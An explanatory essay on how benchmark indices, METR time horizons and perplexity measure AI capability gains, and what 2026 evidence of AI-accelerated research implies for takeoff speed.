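# Measuring rapid capability gains in deployed AI systems, and what they imply about takeoff speed

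## What counts as a rapid gain, and what takeoff speed means

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Estimates of how long takeoff will last range from a few months to a few decades. For a long time, these estimates rested almost entirely on theory, because no AI system did enough research to speed up the development of its successors. Developers now give AI a growing share of their research work, and outside observers have begun to ask whether progress has sped up as a result, and by how much.

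Two organisations supply much of the evidence. Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests the leading developers' models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, let METR study its internal data for about 11 weeks, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. The implications of such a doubling depend a good deal on its shape.

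### Jumps, breaks and compounding

Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising by a steady 15 points a year. In a **level jump**, the index rises once above its trend and then continues at the old rate, for example by gaining 8 points overnight and then 15 a year as before. A **trend break** is a lasting change in the rate, such as a move from 15 to 30 points a year. In **compounding acceleration**, the rate keeps rising because better AI speeds up the development of better AI. For example, the rate might jump to 30 points a year and then grow smoothly by 50% a year, reaching 45 after one year and 67.5 after two.

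| Points gained since the change | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 7.5 | 15 | 30 |
| Level jump | 15.5 | 23 | 38 |
| Trend break | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Compounding acceleration | 16.6 | 37 | 92.5 |

(With *t* in years, the last row is 30 × (1.5^*t* − 1) / ln 1.5.)

After six months, all three cases show about double the expected gain, and the highest and lowest scores differ by only 1.6 points. If each score has an error of a point or two, nobody could tell the cases apart. After two years, the level jump leaves the index 8 points ahead of the old trend, or about six months of ordinary progress, and that lead will never grow. The trend break puts the index two years ahead, and compounding puts it more than four years ahead.

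METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. On the example index, that would be 30 points in 12 months. Either a trend break or a single jump of 15 points, with progress at the old rate before and after it, could produce that total. Telling the two apart requires knowing when in the year the gains arrived and what came after.

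When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the essay *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) raised the question of whether the gain was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. A series can also contain both a one-off jump and a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of progress. On three of the four, a pair of straight lines did best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The reasoning models showed both a jump and a slope two to three times as steep. But on any single measure, several of the other accelerating curves also predicted the data well, and Epoch AI could not estimate a growth rate precisely.

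The definition of a trend break requires the change to be lasting, so applying it also requires a forecast. The post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) is about the time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

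Whether growth counts as acceleration also depends on the scale. A time horizon that grows tenfold every year looks explosive when plotted in hours. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the growth factor is constant, so only a change in that factor counts as acceleration.

### Where the takeoff clock starts and stops

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls both terms slippery in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). She notes that people who expect human-level AI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind. Takeoff looks longer when measured from that milder version than from a stricter one.

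Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to the point when it could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable and that organisations could make it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" also requires enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as the work needs. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could carry AI past 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so automating a fifth of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

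Bostrom starts measuring takeoff roughly where Davidson stops, so the same forecast yields different speeds. Davidson's central guess is three years from 20% to 100%, and then less than a year from human-level AI to superintelligence. That is a three-year takeoff by Davidson's definition and a takeoff of under a year by Bostrom's.

Each of these definitions times changes in what AI can do, so each measures **capability takeoff**. An **impact takeoff** is the period in which AI's effects on the economy, science and technology grow from modest to transformative. Davidson considered timing takeoff by how long annual economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%, and saw great merit in this measure because statisticians can observe it. The drawback is that AI capability could grow extremely fast while bottlenecks hold output back. Firms take time to rebuild their work around a new tool, regulators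 and employees may resist it, and managers may want a person to approve each decision. The delay could end abruptly if a developer kept its best systems for its own research and then released them all at once.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by its impact on progress in physical technology. If AI automated all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves its own software until it is unfathomably superhuman, within months, and soon afterwards delivers technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop. On the slow view, the self-improvement loop has to include the physical supply chain behind AI, so progress is more gradual and visibly affects the physical world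 before science is fully automated. Even on Cotra's slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, because they think automated science would only modestly speed up research or keep it from stagnating.

A takeoff can be fast without any discontinuity. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than its neighbour but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. In the compounding row of the table, the index never leaps, yet in two years it gains three times what it would have gained on the old trend. An observer who waits for a sudden leap as the warning sign could therefore miss a fast takeoff. A sudden leap may also be only a level jump, with no faster growth afterwards.

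### Effective compute and software progress

To turn "how fast" into a number, Davidson needed a unit of distance. Training a model takes a certain amount of compute, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. **Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If one operation with 2025 algorithms achieves what ten achieved with 2020 algorithms, the same chips now deliver ten times the effective compute. For the largest training run:

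effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add. **Software progress** is the part of that growth that comes from better algorithms and would continue even if no one bought more chips.

Takeoff time is then roughly distance divided by speed. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. That is four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible. Rising human investment alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would take 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. A more careful treatment of investment and its bottlenecks raised the estimate to about 12 years. When Davidson let AI take over research tasks as it improved, the estimate fell to about 5 years, and the median over many simulations with varied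 inputs was 2.9. A tenth of those simulations gave 0.8 years or less, and another tenth gave 12.5 or more, a spread so wide that the median deserves little weight. The drop from 12 years to 5 is more informative because it shows how much the estimate depends on AI's contribution to AI research. A known limitation of the framework is that it treats software and compute as the inputs to progress and leaves out data.

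Software progress matters for takeoff because it is the factor AI can speed up soonest, without waiting for new chip factories. Suppose training compute keeps growing at its old pace and software alone must double the growth rate of effective compute. Software progress must then run three times as fast if it now supplies half of that growth, or two and a half times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Cotra (2026) arrives at the same range, 2.5 to 3, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

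### The models that outsiders can test

A **deployed model** is available to users outside the developer, while an **internal model** has so far been used only by the developer. (Some laws also count internal use as deployment.) Most public measurements are of deployed models. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models, published two weeks after its report on Anthropic's internal data. But any speed-up of AI research by AI happens with internal models.

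The head start from using a model before its public release can be very valuable. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, calling the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux added that the productivity gain had moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was describing OpenAI's own product, and the six months is a measure of plans more than output, but the post shows why a developer would not wait for the public release to start using a model.

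Some of the delay comes from the work needed to prepare a model for release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists misuse filters, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal work, and extra training in skills that internal AI research doesn't need, such as slide design. Safety concerns add more delay. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had held Claude Mythos back from the public for four months, and the US government had delayed or restricted releases of Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, according to the note *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026). In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that staff at both companies doubted whether their unreleased models were safe to release. The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part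 2*, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei heads, has committed to a 14-day version, as Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. That is much shorter than the four-month delay in releasing Claude Mythos. Patel expects the gap between internal use and public release to widen, because the drawbacks of releasing its best models will grow for a leading developer while the benefits shrink.

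The one rough figure for the size of this gap comes from Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), which used a chart from METR's report to compute the daily difference between Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The difference averaged about 5 points on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers internal models. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so any earlier use by a small team doesn't count.

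On the example index, four months of progress is 5 points at the old rate and 10 points at 30 points a year. Patel makes the general argument that when progress speeds up, the same gap in time becomes a larger gap in ability. The lag can also distort the trend that outsiders see. If a developer improves its models steadily but holds one back for months, the public series stays flat until the release and then rises suddenly, so a constant internal trend looks like a level jump. If the delays grow longer from model to model, outsiders can see a constant trend even when there is a trend break inside the company.

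### From a measured gain to a takeoff

An argument from test scores to takeoff involves five claims: (1) measured ability has risen; (2) it is rising faster than before; (3) AI's own work on AI research is causing the acceleration; (4) each improvement speeds up the next; and (5) this feedback is strong enough, and lasts long enough, to carry AI far past human ability in a short time. Any of the first four can be true while the next is false.

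The scores may cover only part of what matters. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, but a change would have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data. METR had a similar reservation about Anthropic, that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are hard to define and grade.

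A faster rate may have nothing to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI linked the acceleration it found to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, a change in how developers trained and ran their models. Chan and Huamani report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic, and that METR's researchers guessed AI had caused it. This remains a guess for readers outside the company, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR conceded that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

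Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy combines rate and cause in a single threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible reason. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold; Cotra, reading METR's report, concluded that it already had. However, the threshold does not test for feedback. AI tools could double the pace of research and then improve it no further, which would be a trend break at most. Even the doubled pace might not last, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and researchers then need ever more help to maintain it. Cotra warns that superintelligence could follow within a year, but explicitly only if the acceleration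 compounds. Acceleration that compounds for a while can still run down well short of superintelligence if each new improvement takes more research than the last one saved.

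## Benchmark indices that put all models on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. When a hard one appears, nearly every model scores close to zero, and a few releases later the best models all score close to 100%. For example, GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Measuring whether progress has sped up over several years therefore requires combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this, which Epoch AI used to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

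### From scattered scores to one number

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with ability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the slopes for two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same gain takes about 35 points.

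Now suppose that model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, while model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Solving the formula for ability gives

*C* = *D* + ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*

For A, this is 145.4 + ln(0.39/0.61)/0.08, or about 139.8. For B, it is 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21, or about 149.9. B is ten points ahead, although the two models have never taken the same test. The formula also fills in the scores that nobody has measured:

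| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (139.8) | 39% (measured) | 24% (predicted) |
| Model B (149.9) | 59% (predicted) | 72% (measured) |

The same ten-point difference in ability changes a model's score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 48 on ARC-AGI, so a large gain on a single benchmark is a poor guide to how much a model has improved.

The example took the difficulties and slopes as known, but in practice they have to be estimated from models that have taken both tests. If the formula holds, plotting ln(score / (1 − score)) on one benchmark against the same quantity on the other gives a straight line. The line's steepness is the ratio of the two slopes, and its position shows how much harder one benchmark is than the other. A chain of benchmarks that share models connects the easiest to the hardest, and a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together.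 Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the current index. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because ability is hard to estimate from a score near either end.

Benchmark scores alone do not fix the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. Epoch AI does describe the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

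The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force the best scores to rise in a straight line over time. However, new results can change the scores of old models. Llama 3-70B, which Meta released in April 2024, had an ECI of 119.1 in the data Epoch AI published for its analysis of the years to December 2025, and 122.6 in the data from September 2026.

A single score also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The index therefore depends on the mix of tests and even on how they are divided. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight.

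### The acceleration of 2024

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and fitted a line with one bend to the best scores over time, using data on 149 models up to December 2025. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. Ho and colleagues had already found a break in the same month, with progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95. The acceleration was not obvious at the time, because extending the old trend from the start of September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's models.

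The early part of the line is uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3.5 from March 2022 scores 118.6, with a plausible range of 104 to 122. If the true scores of the 2022 models were near the bottom of their ranges, the old slope would be steeper and the acceleration smaller. Fitting bent lines is also prone to false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

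The four-metric study that Epoch AI published in April 2026 used a harder test. A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so the researchers judged each of eight curves by how well it predicted results for later models that were not used to fit it. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and recorded each curve's average error in predicting scores over the next six months. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process until the data ran out.

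Developers now release models more often, and many small steps can look like faster progress. One version of the data therefore has a value filled in for every day between one record-setting model and the next. The main conclusions held in this version and in the three others.

Besides the ECI, the metrics were the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. The pair of straight lines that did best on every metric except the WeirdML index benefits somewhat from hindsight, because nobody could have separated reasoning models from the rest in the summer of 2024, before the first ones came out. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than that it then settled at a new constant rate.

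Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line. Its data from before reasoning models may cover too short a period to show an acceleration. Epoch AI also suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks with such tight limits on attempts and tools. If so, the acceleration was strongest on the kinds of tasks that developers focused on most in training.

"Reasoning models" is shorthand for several changes that happened within a few months. Developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning and use far more compute on each answer. The timing of the data is not enough to separate these causes.

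In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the two trend lines, this time leaving out data from before 2023. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year and the best reasoning models 14. Some record-setting models are below, with the reasoning trend line's value on each model's release date.

| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | 137.3 |
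| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 162.0 |

These lines help explain how reasoning models could have caused the April 2024 bend, even though OpenAI did not release the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, until 12 September. On that day the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, and the two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A trend line that can bend but not jump has to start climbing early to reach the higher level, so a jump in September would appear as a bend in the spring.

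The table shows no second acceleration. Thirteen record-setting models over 21 months lie close to one straight line. In mid-August 2026 Claude Fable 5 still had the top score, two points below the line's value for that date, and the next three models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within a point and a half of Fable 5. The doubling that METR reported inside Anthropic was therefore not visible in the public index by the end of that summer. That may have changed since. At the end of November, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cited an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the frontier. Either strong autumn releases or a revision of the index could explain the rise from 14.

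### Are the steps on the scale equal?

All these slopes assume an interval scale, on which a one-point gain is the same increase in capability at the top as at the bottom. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. If that is right, the measures can show that one model is better than another, but saying that progress is "twice as fast" has no clear meaning.

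If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be silly to call that pupil 50% better. Converting the marks into an ability score, as the ECI does with models' benchmark results, gives a better measure of the tendency to answer such questions correctly. We still don't know how that tendency relates to being good at maths.

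The other part concerns the logistic curve, which makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was almost identical. Lewis regards the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem, because a different curve would not change the broad shape of the ECI chart. The more serious assumption is that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. The chart could look the same whether progress was speeding up while new benchmarks covered ever wider ranges of ability, or slowing down while they covered narrower ones.

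Lewis thinks something like this may have happened in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, all of which those models are good at. Adding such benchmarks tilts the index towards the new models' strengths. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, which fits this explanation. The straight line on WeirdML also fits, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and its tests did not change partway through.

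The same distortion could affect METR's time horizon. Its tasks come from several collections, ranging from very short software actions to longer projects, and Lewis finds that the trend steepens at about the point where models move from the short actions to the longer projects. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration at that point. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon would then be much weaker evidence of a real acceleration, because in both measures reasoning models would have started taking reasoning tests at the same time.

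Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and the steeper slopes of newer benchmarks may be harmless. Most testing involves recent models, which score near 100% on old, easy benchmarks. Those benchmarks can look shallow because hardly any model now falls on the steep part of their curves. Newer benchmarks may also really be steeper, in which case the slope term in the formula accounts for the difference and the ability estimates are correct. WeirdML cannot settle the dispute because both sides predict its straight line, Epoch AI because developers did not train for it and Lewis because its tests did not change.

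Part of the 2024 finding also holds even if equal score differences don't represent equal gains in capability. o1, released in December 2024, scored higher than every non-reasoning model on Epoch AI's list, including GPT-4.5, which came out two months later and scored 137.6. Stretching the scale cannot reverse this ranking, although a different mix of benchmarks might. The evidence is therefore stronger for the jump that came with reasoning models than for the steeper slope after it, but the slope is what matters for takeoff.

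Another way out is to measure progress in compute. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the training compute, the factor of ten is a real ratio, and finding it only requires knowing when two models are equally good. Ho and colleagues used their index to make an estimate of this kind, though with a formula that again assumes equal steps:

ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

They found *k* by comparing larger and smaller models within the same family, where the algorithms and data are the same, and attributed any rise in *b* over time to better algorithms. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year. But they had only three usable families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and the plausible range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. As Lewis points out, a model with ten times the effective compute is not necessarily ten times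 as capable. That matters less for takeoff models such as Davidson's, which already use effective compute to measure how far AI has to advance.

The most direct check would be to recalculate the index using only benchmarks that span the 2024 break and have similar slopes. If the bend remained, Lewis's explanation would be much weaker. If it disappeared, the result would be hard to interpret, because the ECI's data are already sparse and discarding most of them could hide a real change. Any later acceleration would be easier to check if the set of tests were kept fixed while measuring it. New tests could not then cause a bend, though the shape of the curves would still be open to question.

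### Perplexity as an alternative

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure based on perplexity that needs no benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. A good predictor is also a good compressor of text, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training better compressors drives most advances in AI and that other techniques mainly harness the resulting intelligence.

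Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5, even though they show competitors where the company stands. The aim was for developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and for none to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes perplexity as a good candidate for one of the measures used to set these limits. It also quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly right for this purpose but prefers it to counting compute, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which lowers perplexity even when the amount of compute stays the same.

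Perplexity can track progress over many years without the turnover of tests that affects the ECI, because the same text can be used to test both weak and strong models. However, it still doesn't ensure that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability. Lewis compares prediction error to human reaction time, which has proper units and is somewhat related to intelligence, although halving a person's reaction time doesn't make them twice as intelligent.

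Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks basing a limit on loss has drawbacks that a complete scheme would need to offset. He also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.

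Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue without better pretrained models, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's ECI from its release date and the perplexity of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models were gaining 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) would have continued with perplexity frozen. On this estimate, a cap could at most halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap left developers with no other way to improve.

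Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and miscellaneous text. This addresses critics' objection that OpenAI calculated perplexity on computer code, when recent models train on more code than older ones did. Gaming is harder to rule out, because a developer could deliberately make its model's perplexity look worse. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable, and developers might find subtler tricks with the same effect.

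Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of later training, which is its bigger limitation for detecting a change of pace. If Epoch AI is right, most of the acceleration in 2024 came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and a chart of pretraining loss would have shown little of it.

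## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Points on the ECI have no meaning outside the index, but METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its chart became one of the best known in AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when models succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The chart therefore doesn't show how long a model can work unattended, though many readers think it does.

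### From timed experts to a trend line

The first version used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour exercises in machine-learning research. A typical nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

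METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience, timed them on most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow attempt has less influence than in an ordinary average.) People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On HCAST and RE-Bench, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. For the 21 tasks with no human attempts, METR used its researchers' estimates.

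Each model then tries each task several times, with software tools to act on a computer. METR counts every run as a success or a failure and fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve for the ECI, but it infers how hard a test is from the models' scores, while METR measures difficulty by timing people.

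Suppose a model completes 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The log-odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), are then 1.21 and −1.21. Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, so the log-odds fall by *β* ≈ 0.6 per doubling. They reach zero (50% success) after two doublings, so the model's 50% horizon is two hours. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below two hours, or about 24 minutes. If the best model a year later has a 50% horizon of eight hours, the horizon has doubled twice in 12 months, so the doubling time is six months. The real calculation uses every task, gives less weight to large families of similar tasks, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon across many release dates.

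A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can still be reliable on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a handful of broken ones could ruin the estimate.

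### Seven months, then four

The original estimate of the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted the growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would hardly change.

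o3 was already well above the old trend line. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt nevertheless counted this as slower than some reasonable forecasts. Heavy spending on reinforcement learning could have brought an eight-hour horizon by that summer, and METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes.

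In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and moved the tests to new software. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days (interval 107 to 161) on the enlarged one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not rerun the models from before 2023 on the enlarged suite.

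A doubling time of 207 days multiplies the time horizon by 3.4 in a year, and one of 131 days multiplies it by 6.9. The shorter doubling time agrees with the ECI. At five ECI points per doubling, the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models equal 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 2.0 |
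| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | up to 98 h | 6.8 |

The first five rows are METR's figures from January 2026. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and the newsletter Natural 20 reported the estimate as 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary from April, puts the same model at about 12 hours.

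On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its series and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. An estimate in that range can show that a model is very good at the suite's longest tasks, but not how much better it is than another such model. The series therefore became too imprecise to date a change of pace at about the time outsiders most wanted to know whether there had been one.

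### Why the measure weakened

The main problem was a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still very few for estimating the task length at which a strong model's success rate falls to 50%.

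The curve had also become flatter. METR's first estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon, compared with the usual quarter to a sixth. On a curve this flat, a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the horizon. If the model's true success rate on 14.5-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, a difference of about three tasks out of 31, its horizon would be about 31 hours. On the steeper curve of the worked example, the same error would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.6.

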